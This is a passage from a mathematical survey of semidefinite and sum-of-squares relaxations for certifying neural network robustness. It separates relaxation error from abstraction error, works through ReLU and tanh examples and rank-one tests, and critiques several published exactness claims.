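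| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.386 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.039 | 0.450 |

One redundant constraint removes all the loss that the second layer adds. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two outputs. They are equal in the real network, so $y_1(y_2-y_1)\ge0$ holds. In the vector picture, this constraint becomes $\mathbf y_1\cdot\mathbf y_2\ge\|\mathbf y_1\|^2$, and the second neuron's sector constraint is $\mathbf y_1\cdot\mathbf y_2\ge\|\mathbf y_2\|^2$. Together they force $\mathbf y_1=\mathbf y_2$, which restores the one-layer bound. The slope constraint on the pair, which DeepSDP uses across layers, changes no value in the last column because the optimal vectors already satisfy it.

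Zhang found an equally clear contrast between one layer and several in experiments on handwritten digits. He took a network with two convolutional layers and a final hidden layer of 100 neurons, and applied the least-squares problem to its first layer, its first two layers and all three. Each test solved 1,000 problems over a range of radii, using one image as the starting point and the network's outputs for another image as the target. A problem counted as exact if the optimal matrix was numerically of rank one. The success rate was 100% for one layer and 0% for two or more, apart from numerical trouble at very small and very large radii. The success rate does not measure the size of the relaxation error, because a small error fails the rank test just as a large one does.

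Whether the relaxation is exact depends on the perturbation and target sizes even for one layer. Zhang approached the original half-space problem by increasing the radius $\rho$ on a network with one layer of 50 neurons. The relaxation was exact for $\rho$ from 0.07 to 0.4 and above 60, and loose in between. Below 0.07 the program had no solution, which proved that no input could reach the target.

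### Rank-one conditions for DeepSDP

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, study when DeepSDP is exact for linear outputs over a set of inputs. They use the three ReLU constraints on each neuron, but no pre-activation bounds or constraints between neurons. If the lifted program has a rank-one optimal matrix, the last column of that matrix gives an actual input and the network's output for it, so the bound is exact.

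For a single neuron $\max(0,x+b)$ with $x$ in an interval, they prove exactness if the neuron's input at the midpoint of the interval is not negative. A neuron with $b=0$ and an interval centred at $-1$ shows what happens otherwise. Let $x$ lie within $\epsilon$ of $-1$, so that $p^*=\max(0,\epsilon-1)$. The identity

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}4-y=\tfrac14\big(\epsilon^2-(x+1)^2\big)+y(x-y)+\Big(y-\frac{x+1}2\Big)^2$$

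proves the bound $\epsilon^2/4$, and for $\epsilon\le2$ no choice of weights improves it. For $\epsilon\ge2$ the bound is exact, although the midpoint condition still fails, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In this example, the relaxation error grows with the perturbation size $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon^2/4$ until it peaks at $\tfrac14$ when $\epsilon=1$, then falls as $(1-\epsilon/2)^2$ and reaches zero at $\epsilon=2$. Adding pre-activation bounds removes this error entirely. When $\epsilon<1$, the bounds imply that the neuron is always inactive, and when $\epsilon>1$, they give the chord, which limits the output to $\epsilon-1$.

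Azuma and colleagues also state that DeepSDP is always exact for one hidden layer when the inputs form a ball. This cannot be right, because DeepSDP is loose in the example above, where the input interval is a one-dimensional ball. The proof goes wrong when it replaces each neuron's vector by its component along $e$, because it treats certain coefficients as constants although they depend on the vectors.

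Requiring non-negative midpoints does not rescue the claim either. Take the unit disc and three unit vectors $w_1,w_2,w_3$ at 120° to each other. Six neurons without biases, one for each $w_k$ and one for each $-w_k$, have outputs that add up to

$$|w_1^\top x|+|w_2^\top x|+|w_3^\top x| ,$$

and the largest value over the disc is 2. The semidefinite program may represent the two input coordinates by perpendicular vectors of length $1/\sqrt2$, both perpendicular to $e$. Every neuron's input vector then has length $1/\sqrt2$, and its output vector can have a component of $1/(2\sqrt2)$ along $e$. Six of these add up to $3/\sqrt2\approx2.121$, so the relaxation error is at least 0.121, even though every neuron's input at the centre of the disc is zero.

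For a box of inputs, Azuma and colleagues prove exactness when the first weight matrix is the identity. The network then splits into separate neurons, and the proof applies the one-neuron result to each. The proof therefore needs the midpoint condition on every coordinate, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. The result does not cover networks in which a neuron combines several inputs, for which the DeepSDP measurements show an average error of about 5% with one hidden layer.

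### Between the exact problem and the semidefinite program

Restoring part of the rank condition produces a sequence of problems between the exact one and the semidefinite program. Chiu and Zhang allow the moment matrix to have rank at most $r$. They minimise the margin by which the correct class beats a wrong one, over all inputs within a given Euclidean distance of an image. If $p_r$ is the optimal value for rank limit $r$, and $n$ counts the input variables and hidden neurons, then

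$$p^*=p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots\ge p_{n+1}=d_Q .$$

The total drop along this chain is the relaxation error. Every problem in it except the last is non-convex and NP-hard in general.

Writing a rank-$r$ matrix as $UU^\top$, where $U$ has $r$ columns, reduces the number of unknowns from about $n^2/2$ to about $nr$ and ensures that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. An ordinary local solver can then look for a minimum, but a local minimum only shows that the margin can be that small, not that it can't be smaller.

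The proof comes from the constraint weights the solver returns with its solution. Substituting them into the weight program gives a valid bound even if they are slightly wrong. If the resulting matrix has a negative eigenvalue, the bound is lowered by that eigenvalue's size times $R^2$, a limit on the trace of the solution matrix. When the local minimum is global and the constraints satisfy a regularity condition, the weights prove that it is global. If it is not global, they give a direction in which adding a column to $U$ improves the solution.

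The weight program is the same for every rank limit $r$, so the weights cannot prove a bound above $d_Q$, even though $p_r$ can be larger. Chiu and Zhang describe their relaxation as at least as tight as the semidefinite program, which is true of the relaxation's optimal value but not of the certificate. The method makes $d_Q$ much faster to compute without reducing relaxation error. It reaches $d_Q$ when $r$ is at least the rank of the semidefinite program's optimal matrix, and in their experiments a rank of at most 10 was enough for strong certificates.

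Their networks were trained adversarially, with attacked images added to the training data. No exact solver finished on these networks, so the certified share of test images is compared with the share that attacks failed to break. The attacks left 77.4% of the test images correctly classified, and the low-rank method, strengthened with pre-activation bounds, certified 76.2%. The true share of robust images lies between these figures, so relaxation error and solver shortfalls together lower the certified share by at most 1.2 percentage points.

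Linear-programming methods certified only 20.9% of images, missing at least 55 percentage points of robust images, mostly because the triangle relaxation is loose. α,β-CROWN, which splits neurons into active and inactive cases and would be exact with unlimited time, certified 67.2% within its time limit.

These percentages measure how often a certificate succeeds, not how large its error is. A certificate succeeds whenever its error is smaller than the network's true margin, so a network with wide margins can have a high certified percentage even when the relaxation error is substantial.

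## Separating the lifting step from the weakened matrix cone

Relaxation error on ReLU networks has two causes. The semidefinite program may omit some products of its constraints, and even with every product included, it allows matrices that no mixture of real signals could produce. An exact convex reformulation by Brown and colleagues makes it possible to separate the two causes.

### An exact program over completely positive matrices

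The reformulation describes each neuron by two non-negative variables, its output $y$ and the excess $r=y-t$ of that output over the input $t$, so the ReLU rule is again $yr=0$. Brown and colleagues split the network's inputs into positive and negative parts in the same way, and turn each inequality into an equation with a non-negative slack variable, so that $x\le3$, for example, becomes $x+s=3$ with $s\ge0$. If the vector $v$ collects all these variables, the verification problem is to maximise $c^\top v$ subject to linear equations $a_j^\top v=b_j$, the products $y_ir_i=0$, and $v\ge0$.

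Lifting replaces $vv^\top$ by a matrix $V$. The program is

$$\max\ c^\top v\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_j^\top v=b_j,\quad a_j^\top Va_j=b_j^2,\quad V_{y_ir_i}=0,\quad Z=\begin{bmatrix}V&v\\v^\top&1\end{bmatrix}\ \text{completely positive}.$$

A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of outer products of non-negative vectors with themselves. The program includes each linear equation and a squared copy, which Brown and colleagues call a self-quadratic constraint. They prove that the program's value equals the true worst case $p^*$ when the input set is bounded. The program is convex, but it is no easier than the original problem, because testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

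They deduce the theorem from a general result that Burer published in 2009. For a network, a direct argument is short. Write $Z$ as a sum over $k$ of outer products of non-negative vectors $(v^k,\xi_k)$. The bottom-right entry gives $\sum_k\xi_k^2=1$. For an equation $a^\top v=b$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$b^2=\Big(\sum_k\xi_k\,a^\top v^k\Big)^2\le\sum_k\xi_k^2\ \sum_k(a^\top v^k)^2=b^2 .$$

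Equality holds throughout, so $a^\top v^k=\xi_kb$ for every $k$, and each factor satisfies the linear equations with the right-hand side scaled by $\xi_k$. The lifted ReLU rule is $\sum_ky_i^kr_i^k=0$. Since no term in this sum is negative, every term is zero, and each factor also satisfies the ReLU rule.

If $\xi_k>0$, the vector $v^k/\xi_k$ is therefore a signal that the network produces. If $\xi_k=0$, the vector $v^k$ solves the equations with zeros on the right-hand side, so it must be zero when the input set is bounded. The objective $c^\top v$ is then a weighted average, with weights $\xi_k^2$, of values that the network attains, so it cannot exceed $p^*$.

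A matrix that is merely positive semidefinite also has factors, but their entries may be negative. The Cauchy–Schwarz step does not depend on their signs, so these factors still satisfy the linear equations. The ReLU step fails because positive and negative values of $y_i^kr_i^k$ can cancel.

### Missing products and the matrix cone

The simplest tractable substitute for a completely positive matrix is a doubly non-negative one, which is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. The two sets of matrices are the same up to size four by four, but from five by five upward some doubly non-negative matrices are not completely positive. This substitution turns the program into an ordinary semidefinite program called the doubly non-negative relaxation.

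The entries of $Z$ are products of pairs of non-negative quantities, so requiring them to be non-negative adds redundant quadratic constraints such as $y_ir_j\ge0$ and $y(3-x)\ge0$. Brown and colleagues prove that the product of any two linear inequalities in the program then holds automatically. Let $\hat d$ be the bound from this full set of products, and let $d_Q$ be the bound from a family that contains only some of them. For an exactly described ReLU network,

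$$d_Q-p^*=(d_Q-\hat d)+(\hat d-p^*).$$

The difference $d_Q-\hat d$ is the loss from missing products, and $\hat d-p^*$ is the loss from the weakened cone. Adding more constraints of the kind already in use can remove the first loss but not the second.

For one neuron, $y=\max(0,x)$ on $[-1,3]$, missing products explain everything. The exact constraints gave the bound $\tfrac78$ on $y-3x/4$, against a true worst case of $\tfrac34$, and the chord of the ReLU graph closed the gap. The products $y(3-x)\ge0$ and $r(x+1)\ge0$ have the same effect:

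$$\tfrac34-\big(y-\tfrac34x\big)=\tfrac34\Big(1-\tfrac y3-r\Big)^2+\tfrac1{12}\,y(3-x)+\tfrac34\,r(x+1)-\tfrac43\,yr .$$

The last term is zero for ReLU, and the others are non-negative. The doubly non-negative relaxation therefore contains the chord without anyone adding it.

Two neurons are enough to show a loss from the cone. Take the network from the discussion of pair constraints, $y_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ and $y_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$, where $y_1+y_2$ has the true maximum 2. Products of the ReLU variables alone could not bring the bound below $4/\sqrt3\approx2.309$. Products that combine the box with the ReLU variables do better:

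$$\begin{aligned}\tfrac{13}6-(y_1+y_2)={}&r_1(1+x_2)+r_2(1-x_2)+\tfrac34(1-x_1^2)+\tfrac1{12}(1-x_2^2)\\&+\tfrac1{12}(x_2+3r_1-3r_2)^2+\tfrac34\big(r_1+r_2+x_1-\tfrac43\big)^2-\tfrac32(y_1r_1+y_2r_2).\end{aligned}$$

This proves a bound of about 2.167, and slightly better weights lower it to $\sqrt{10}-1\approx2.162$. An average over four points shows that no pairwise products can lower it further.

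| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Weight | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.474 | 1.949 | 0.316 | −0.051 | 0.316 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.474 | 0.316 | 1.949 | 0.316 | −0.051 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.949 | −0.684 | 0.949 | 1.316 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.026 | −0.684 | 0.949 | 1.316 | 0.949 |

The inputs are corners of the box, but the outputs are not the network's, and some of the numbers that should be non-negative are negative. The averages of $y_1r_1$ and $y_2r_2$ are still zero, and the product of any two of the eight quantities $1\pm x_1$, $1\pm x_2$, $y_1$, $y_2$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ has a non-negative average. The moment matrix is therefore doubly non-negative, and the average of $y_1+y_2$ is $\sqrt{10}-1$.

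| Constraints | Bound on $y_1+y_2$ | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|
| box and exact ReLU constraints | 2.414 | 0.414 |
| the same, with $r_1r_2\ge0$ | 2.309 | 0.309 |
| every pairwise product | 2.162 | 0.162 |
| completely positive matrix | 2 | 0 |

Missing products cause 0.252 of the original error of 0.414, and the weakened cone causes the remaining 0.162. This calculation uses the distances to the sides of the box as its non-negative input variables. Splitting each input into positive and negative parts, as Brown and colleagues do, creates further products and might give a smaller bound.

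### Removing constraints one group at a time

The ablation study by Brown and colleagues, discussed earlier, started from the doubly non-negative relaxation. They drew the weights and biases of the 100 ten-neuron networks uniformly between $-1$ and 1 and let both inputs range over $[-1,0.1]$. Deleting the linear input constraints increased the error least and sometimes left the result exact. Deleting entrywise non-negativity or the squared network equations produced the relative errors in the tens of thousands.

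In theory, these two deletions leave almost every such network without a finite bound. If the squared equations are missing, only the averages of $y_i$, $r_i$ and the network's input have to satisfy the neuron's equation, so the averages of $y_i$ and $r_i$ can grow together without limit. Large enough diagonal entries for $y_i$ and $r_i$ keep the matrix positive semidefinite while $V_{y_ir_i}=0$.

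If entrywise non-negativity is missing instead, the average of $x^2$ is unbounded, because its bound came from the product of the box's two slack variables. In the vector picture, the circle containing the vector for $y_i$ can then be arbitrarily large. In both cases, a single negative output weight makes the computed minimum minus infinity, and only about one network in a thousand has no such weight. The finite errors presumably reflect where the numerical solver stopped, so they are evidence that the bounds were useless but don't measure how loose the programs were.

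### Whether the older programs omit the squared equations

Brown and colleagues' theorem about factors is evidence against their own conclusion that DeepSDP and the semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues both leave out the squared network equations. If that conclusion were right, much of the older programs' error would come from these missing constraints.

Both older programs write a neuron's input as $Wx+b$ wherever it occurs, without a separate variable for it. Given any feasible matrix for such a program, we can define the vector for $t$ in each factor as $Wx+b$, with $b$ multiplied by $\xi_k$. The network equation then holds in every factor, and the theorem implies that its squared copy holds as well, so substitution automatically includes the squared equations.

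Brown and colleagues introduce the omission when they translate the program of Raghunathan and colleagues into their own variables. They add $r$ as a separate variable and keep only the linear equation that links it to the others. The result is weaker than the original, although they describe the two as equivalent. One neuron on $[-1,3]$ shows the difference. With the box, the exact ReLU constraints and $y(3-y)\ge0$, the original form bounds $y-3x/4$ by $\tfrac78$. In the translated form, the averages can be $x=-1$, $y$ just below 3 and $r$ just below 4, provided the entry for $r^2$ is very large. The bound rises to $\tfrac{15}4$, the same as when the family has no sector constraint.

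Their translation of DeepSDP also contains a discrepancy in the opposite direction. For a pair of neurons, DeepSDP's slope constraint requires $y_ir_j+y_jr_i$ to be non-negative, whereas Brown and colleagues require each product to be non-negative. This makes no difference for actual signals, but a lifted matrix can satisfy the constraint on the sum while violating one of the constraints on the products, so their version is stronger than DeepSDP.

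These errors affect the comparison with earlier work, but not the exactness theorem or the finding that the doubly non-negative relaxation is usually tight. Brown and colleagues report median gaps for the older programs that are orders of magnitude larger than those of the full relaxation, but they do not say in their account of the experiment whether they ran the older programs in the original or the translated form. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim that existing semidefinite programs omit constraints needed to define the network, but does not test it. The substituted programs do lack products such as $r_ir_j\ge0$, and products of the box inequalities with the ReLU variables.

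### The sum-of-squares hierarchy

More general proofs can remove the loss from the cone. The S-procedure multiplies each constraint by a non-negative constant. The moment/sum-of-squares hierarchy, which Lasserre introduced in 2001, allows the multipliers to be polynomials that are sums of squares. At order $\omega$, a proof of the bound $d$ has the form

$$d-h=\sigma_0+\sum_i\sigma_iq_i,$$

where every $\sigma$ is a sum of squares and no term has degree above $2\omega$. An equation may have any polynomial of suitable degree as its multiplier. At order 1 the multipliers of quadratic constraints are constants, so the bound is $d_Q$. A proof at one order remains valid at the next, which gives a ladder

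$$d_Q=d^{(1)}\ \ge\ d^{(2)}\ \ge\ d^{(3)}\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ p_Q .$$

Magron and Wang explain in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) that, by a theorem of Putinar, the bounds converge to $p_Q$ if the constraints imply, through a proof of the same kind, that all variables lie in some ball. A ReLU network over a box meets this condition because the identity $t^2-y^2=(t-y)^2+2y(t-y)$ limits each neuron's output by the size of its input. The ladder removes only relaxation error, so for a tanh network with a loose sector it converges to the maximum over the sector and leaves the abstraction error unchanged.

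Magron and Wang illustrate the first step with the product $x_1x_2$ on the unit square, whose minimum is 0. From the constraints $x_i(1-x_i)\ge0$, order 1 proves

$$x_1x_2+\tfrac18=\tfrac12\big(x_1+x_2-\tfrac12\big)^2+\tfrac12x_1(1-x_1)+\tfrac12x_2(1-x_2),$$

which gives only $x_1x_2\ge-\tfrac18$. Averaging over the two points where $x_1=\tfrac14(1\pm\sqrt3)$ and $x_2=\tfrac12-x_1$ shows that no other weights improve it. For every smaller error, some higher order provides a proof. The missing product $x_1\cdot x_2\ge0$ would settle the matter at order 1.

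Order 2 can derive products of this kind when the family contains only the linear inequalities. For the neuron on $[-1,3]$,

$$3\,y(3-x)=y^2(3-x)+(3-x)^2y-(3-x)\,yr .$$

The first two terms multiply the inequalities $3-x\ge0$ and $y\ge0$ by squares, and the last contains the ReLU equation. In the same way,

$$r(x+1)=r^2(x+1)+(x+1)^2r-(x+1)\,yr .$$

Order 2 therefore proves the chord, and the relaxation error for this neuron is zero whatever the output quantity.

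A related ladder starts from the doubly non-negative relaxation. Parrilo constructed a sequence of ever smaller cones that contain the completely positive matrices and have nothing else in common. The doubly non-negative cone is the first of them, and a semidefinite program can optimise over each one. On the side of the weights, where completely positive matrices correspond to copositive ones, step $k$ accepts a matrix $M$ if

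$$\Big(\sum_ia_i^2\Big)^k\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,a_i^2a_j^2$$

is a sum of squares. Brown and colleagues propose this sequence as a systematic way to trade computing time for accuracy, but tested only its first step.

Matrix size is the obstacle in both ladders. According to Magron and Wang, the matrix at order $\omega$ for $n$ variables has size proportional to $\binom{n+\omega}{\omega}$. A network with two inputs and ten hidden neurons has 12 variables, so its matrix has 13 rows at order 1 and 91 at order 2. The matrix for the digit classifier with 200 neurons had 986 rows at order 1 and would have 486,591 at order 2.

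### Networks for which order 2 is exact

Sparse connections can keep the order-2 relaxation manageable, because a proof can then treat small groups of neurons separately. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) gives conditions under which such a proof is exact for a network with one hidden layer and a box of inputs.

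The theorem uses a graph of the neurons whose pre-activations can change sign, with an edge between two neurons whenever some input coordinate feeds both. Each neuron may have at most one neighbour in this graph. The inputs that two neighbours share must influence both neurons through a single linear combination. Whatever value that combination takes, each neuron must be able to switch between active and inactive through its own private inputs. The output quantity may depend on a pair's inputs only through the shared combination and each neuron's private contribution. Under these conditions, the order-2 bound for the separate groups equals $p^*$.

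The central step is to describe the convex hull of a pair's signals. Let $\tau$ be the shared combination, scaled to range over $[-1,1]$. At $\tau=-1$ and at $\tau=1$, the convex hull of each neuron's inputs and outputs is a triangle, and the two neurons vary independently. Every signal of the pair is a mixture of signals at these two ends. A point therefore belongs to the pair's convex hull exactly when each neuron's part, together with $\tau$, belongs to that neuron's own hull. Any valid linear inequality for the pair is then a sum of single-neuron inequalities, so order 2 only has to prove those, and the pairs that the theorem covers need no joint constraint on the two outputs.

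The proof takes its certificates for single neurons from earlier work by Azuma and colleagues. In the 2025 version of that work, exactness for a neuron on an interval depended on a condition on the interval's midpoint, which the 2026 theorem does not state. For an interval, the identities for $y(3-x)$ and $r(x+1)$ show how order 2 makes the condition unnecessary. But the argument for pairs needs certificates for a neuron on a two-dimensional rectangle of inputs, and for those it relies on the result from Azuma and colleagues.

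An example network has four inputs in $[-1,1]$ and four neurons with inputs $\tfrac12x_1+x_2$, $-\tfrac12x_1+x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_2+2$. The first two neurons share $x_1$, the third shares no input with the others, and the fourth is always active. The output is the first neuron plus the fourth plus twice the second, minus the third. Its maximum is $\tfrac{13}2$, at $(-1,1,1,-1)$. A solver found an order-2 certificate for the first two neurons whose coefficients matched to within $1.5\times10^{-8}$.

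The theorem does not cover fully connected layers, because all their neurons share all their inputs. It also does not cover the two-neuron network with the cone loss of 0.162, because its neurons share two independent input directions and have no private inputs. Azuma and colleagues leave open the cases of neurons with several neighbours, graphs with cycles, and pairs that share more than one direction.

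### Searching over rank-two matrices

Zhang and colleagues keep the doubly non-negative relaxation and solve it with a low-rank search like that of Chiu and Zhang. They write the matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns, and require every entry of $YY^\top$ to be non-negative. A local solver starts from the network's state at the midpoint of the input box.

As in the earlier method, the constraint weights prove a local solution optimal if they make a certain matrix positive semidefinite. In Chiu and Zhang's method, the weights are unique under a regularity condition. Here that condition fails because many entries are zero at once, so there are many valid sets of weights, and a set that doesn't make the matrix positive semidefinite is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues therefore search the valid sets for the one that maximizes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue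 is not negative, the solution is optimal for the relaxation.

Because $Y$ has only two columns, its rows are vectors in the plane. No two of them form an angle of more than 90 degrees, so they all fit into one quarter of the plane, and rotating that quarter onto the positive one gives a factorisation without negative entries. Every matrix that the method can reach is therefore completely positive, and its value is an average of outputs that the network attains. These experiments are minimisation problems, so apart from rounding, the local solver cannot return a value below the true minimum. Whenever the optimality proof succeeds, the relaxation is therefore exact for that network.

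Zhang and colleagues report success on 95% of instances for networks like those in the ablation study. They describe this figure once as agreement with the mixed-integer optimum and once as finding the global optimum of the relaxation. They also varied the width of a single hidden layer and the number of four-neuron hidden layers, testing 100 random networks per configuration. The method reached the optimum of the relaxation in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the configuration. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, so most of the failures came from the local search. In 0.075% of cases, the value matched the exact one, but the solver ran out of time before it found a proof.

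All these networks were small, with random weights and two inputs. The timing comparison used a different test, in which every weight was 1, every bias 0 and only one input was allowed. The standard solver ran out of memory at 11 layers of 11 neurons, and the time for the two-column search grew far more slowly. The search does not prove optimality, and that proof still requires a semidefinite program as large as the relaxation. The relaxed solution also need not have rank one or two for the relaxation to be exact. Brown and colleagues give a network that computes $-(|x_1|+|x_2|)$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$ and attains its minimum of $-2$ at all four corners. Their solver returned $-2.0002$, and they factored the solution matrix into four non-negative parts, one for each corner. A test that required rank one would wrongly count this relaxation as loose.

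## Measuring both errors on one network

When the QC family does not describe the network exactly, as with tanh, measuring the two errors requires a separate estimate of $p_Q$. The best starting point for this estimate is the moment matrix that the semidefinite program produces along with its bound.

### The procedure

These steps work for any activation function, provided that every constraint in the family is valid.

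1. Solve the semidefinite program. Keep the bound $d_Q$ and the optimal moment matrix $Z$. A solver that searches for weights also returns $Z$, as the multiplier of its matrix inequality.
2. Check whether $Z$ has rank one. If it does, the relaxation error is zero.
3. Read off the input from the entries of $Z$ that pair each input variable with the constant 1, and run the network on it. If the output quantity equals $d_Q$, both errors are zero. If $Z$ has rank one but the output quantity is smaller, $Z$ contains a point that satisfies every constraint and that the network cannot produce.
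4. If $Z$ has a higher rank, bracket $p_Q$. A local search over the described set gives a lower limit. A global solver for quadratic programs, or a higher order of the sum-of-squares hierarchy, gives an upper limit.
5. Bracket $p^*$. An attack gives a lower limit, and an exact solver or a branching verifier gives an upper one.
6. Report an interval for each error.

If $p^*$ lies in $[a,b]$ and $p_Q$ lies in $[A,B]$, then

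$$\max(0,A-b)\le p_Q-p^*\le B-a,\qquad \max(0,d_Q-B)\le d_Q-p_Q\le d_Q-A .$$

### The rank test

If $Z=\xi\xi^\top$ with $\xi=(1,x,y)$, then each lifted constraint $\langle A_i,Z\rangle\ge0$ is the original constraint evaluated at $(x,y)$. So $(x,y)$ lies in the described set, and the output quantity there equals $d_Q$. Therefore $p_Q=d_Q$.

If the family also describes the activation exactly, $y$ is the network's real output and $x$ is a worst-case input. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* proves this for a ReLU network $G$ with one hidden layer. The problem is to maximize the distance $\|G(w)-G(w_0)\|$ over all inputs $w$ within distance $\epsilon$ of a given input $w_0$. The paper calls this maximum the local Lipschitz constant, although it is a distance, not a ratio.

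The QC family there contains the equation $y_ir_i=0$ for each neuron, where $r_i$ is again the amount by which the output exceeds the input. It also requires every product of two of the quantities 1, $y_i$ and $r_i$ to be non-negative. The theorem states that if the optimal moment matrix has rank one, the bound is exact and the matrix contains a worst-case input. To prove this, we write the matrix as the outer product of $(1,h_2,h_3)$ with itself. The ball constraint keeps $h_2$ within $\epsilon$ of $w_0$. The equations and the inequalities from products with 1 are the exact ReLU constraints, so $h_3$ is the ReLU output for the input $h_2$, and the network's output moves by exactly the certified distance.

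The paper tests the theorem on two networks. The first has three inputs, six neurons and three outputs, with random weights. For $\epsilon=0.1$ the program returned 0.1088 in 0.053 seconds, and the matrix had rank one up to numerical accuracy. The recovered input was at distance 0.1000 from $w_0$ and moved the output by 0.1088, so the bound was exact. This case was easy because, with the paper's weights, only two of the six neurons can switch at this radius.

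The second network is a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, too large for the program to handle directly. At $\epsilon=0.1$, all but 26 neurons were always active or always inactive on the ball. The paper replaced the active ones with their linear formulas and deleted the inactive ones, which leaves the function unchanged on the ball. The smaller program took 2,289 seconds and returned 0.1416. The matrix again had rank one, and the recovered image changed the original network's output by 0.1416.

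This distance also implies that no image within distance 0.1 is misclassified. The correct class led the runner-up by 0.2101, so the output must move by at least $0.2101/\sqrt2\approx0.1485$ to change the label.

The paper also says that the test's conclusion cannot be drawn for two older constraint families. This is correct for constraints that use only slopes, because many functions satisfy them, but not for the DeepSDP family of Fazlyab and colleagues, which contains the exact constraints for each neuron. The proof uses only these constraints and the ball, and Azuma and colleagues rely on the same rank-one condition for DeepSDP. The additional products can lower the bound, and so make rank one more likely, but the test is valid without them.

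For exact ReLU families, we can tell whether $Z$ has rank one from the inputs alone. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* proves that if the vectors for a neuron's inputs all point along the vector $e$ for the constant 1, so does the vector for its output. Applying this layer by layer shows that $Z$ has rank one whenever the variance $Z_{xx}-Z_{1x}^2$ of every input $x$ is zero. The variance is also easier to interpret than an eigenvalue, because we can compare it with the width of the input box.

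### Rank one with the wrong function

For the tanh neuron on $[0,2]$, with the box and fitted sector, the certificate bounds $y-\alpha x$ by 1.036, where $\alpha\approx0.482$. The optimal matrix has rank one and contains the point $(x,y)=(2,2)$, so the relaxation error is zero. At $x=2$ the network returns $\tanh2\approx0.964$, so $y-\alpha x$ is 0. The difference between this value and the bound does not measure the abstraction error, because $x=2$ need not be the worst input. A gradient search from $x=2$ finds the true maximum, 0.283, at $x\approx0.907$.

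The point $(2,2)$ determines the bound, so the constraint to add is any valid one that excludes this point, such as the output bound $y\le\tanh2$.

For recurrent systems, a mismatch can produce a whole activation function. In *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*, Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025) study a linear system in feedback with neurons that all use the same activation function. They ask whether the state returns to zero for every such function that passes through the origin and has slopes between 0 and 1. To test this, they use a semidefinite program to search for a quadratic storage function and weights on the slope constraints. If the program has no solution, its dual has one, which includes a matrix $H$ for the state and the neuron outputs.

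If $H$ has rank one, it gives a state $h_1$, the neuron inputs $z^*$ and the outputs $w^*$. The dual constraints ensure that the slope between any two of the points $(z_i^*,w_i^*)$, and between each point and the origin, lies between 0 and 1. Therefore, joining the points by straight lines and holding the function constant beyond the outermost ones gives a function in the allowed class. With this function, the system maps $h_1$ to either $h_1$ or $-h_1$. Gyotoku and colleagues assume a sign condition that excludes $-h_1$, so the system stays at $h_1$ and is not stable. The continuous-time version, *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (2024), needs only the rank condition.

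In one of their examples, with two states and four neurons, the recovered points are

| Neuron | Input $z_i^*$ | Output $w_i^*$ | $\tanh z_i^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9277 | −0.0513 | −0.730 |
| 2 | −1.2417 | −0.0582 | −0.846 |
| 3 | −0.4440 | −0.0513 | −0.417 |
| 4 | 0.9210 | 0.0151 | 0.726 |

The destabilising function is almost flat and looks nothing like tanh. A proof that uses only the slope constraints cannot show that this system is stable with tanh neurons, whatever storage function it uses, because the proof would also apply to the almost flat function. The tanh system may still be stable. A fitted sector would exclude the almost flat function, but it is valid only if the neuron inputs stay within a known range.

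For ReLU, a rank condition can settle the question for the actual activation. Gyotoku and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Yuno and co-authors with a condition that proves a ReLU feedback system is not stable. *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) also starts from an accurate description of ReLU but does not establish how its sequence of dual programs behaves in the limit.

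### A moment matrix of rank two

Take the neuron $y=\max(0,x)$ on $[-1,3]$ with the exact ReLU constraints and the output quantity $y-3x/4$, for which the certified bound was $\tfrac78$ and the true worst case $\tfrac34$. In the order $(1,x,y)$, the optimal moment matrix is

$$Z=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.5&1.25\\0.5&4&2.5\\1.25&2.5&2.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

The optimal matrix has eigenvalues 0, 1.38 and 6.12, so its rank is two. No other matrix attains the bound. The proof of $\tfrac78$ puts positive weights on the box constraint, the sector constraint and the square $(y-\tfrac x2-1)^2$, so all three must average to zero at any matrix that attains the bound, and this fixes every entry.

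$Z$ is the average of the tables of products for the points $(2.436,\,2.218)$ and $(-1.436,\,0.282)$. Neither point lies on the ReLU graph, since the correct outputs are 2.436 and 0. Other mixtures give the same matrix, such as one with weight $\tfrac58$ on $(2,2)$ and $\tfrac38$ on $(-2,0)$. Both of these points lie on the graph, but the second has an input outside the interval. $Z$ alone therefore does not determine whether the activation constraint or the box constraint fails at individual points.

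The recovered input is 0.5, where the network gives $0.5-0.375=0.125$. This is far below both the bound and the true value of 0.75, because 0.5 is an average of two very different inputs. The variance of $x$ is 3.75, close to 4, the largest possible for a quantity confined to $[-1,3]$. A gradient search from 0.5 moves right and reaches 0.75 at $x=3$. Moving the mixture's inputs into the interval also gives 0.75, since $-1.436$ becomes $-1$, where the network has that value.

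To bound $p_Q$ from above, split the interval at 0 and solve one program for each half with the same activation constraints. Both halves give 0.75. On $[-1,0]$ and $[0,3]$ respectively, the proofs are

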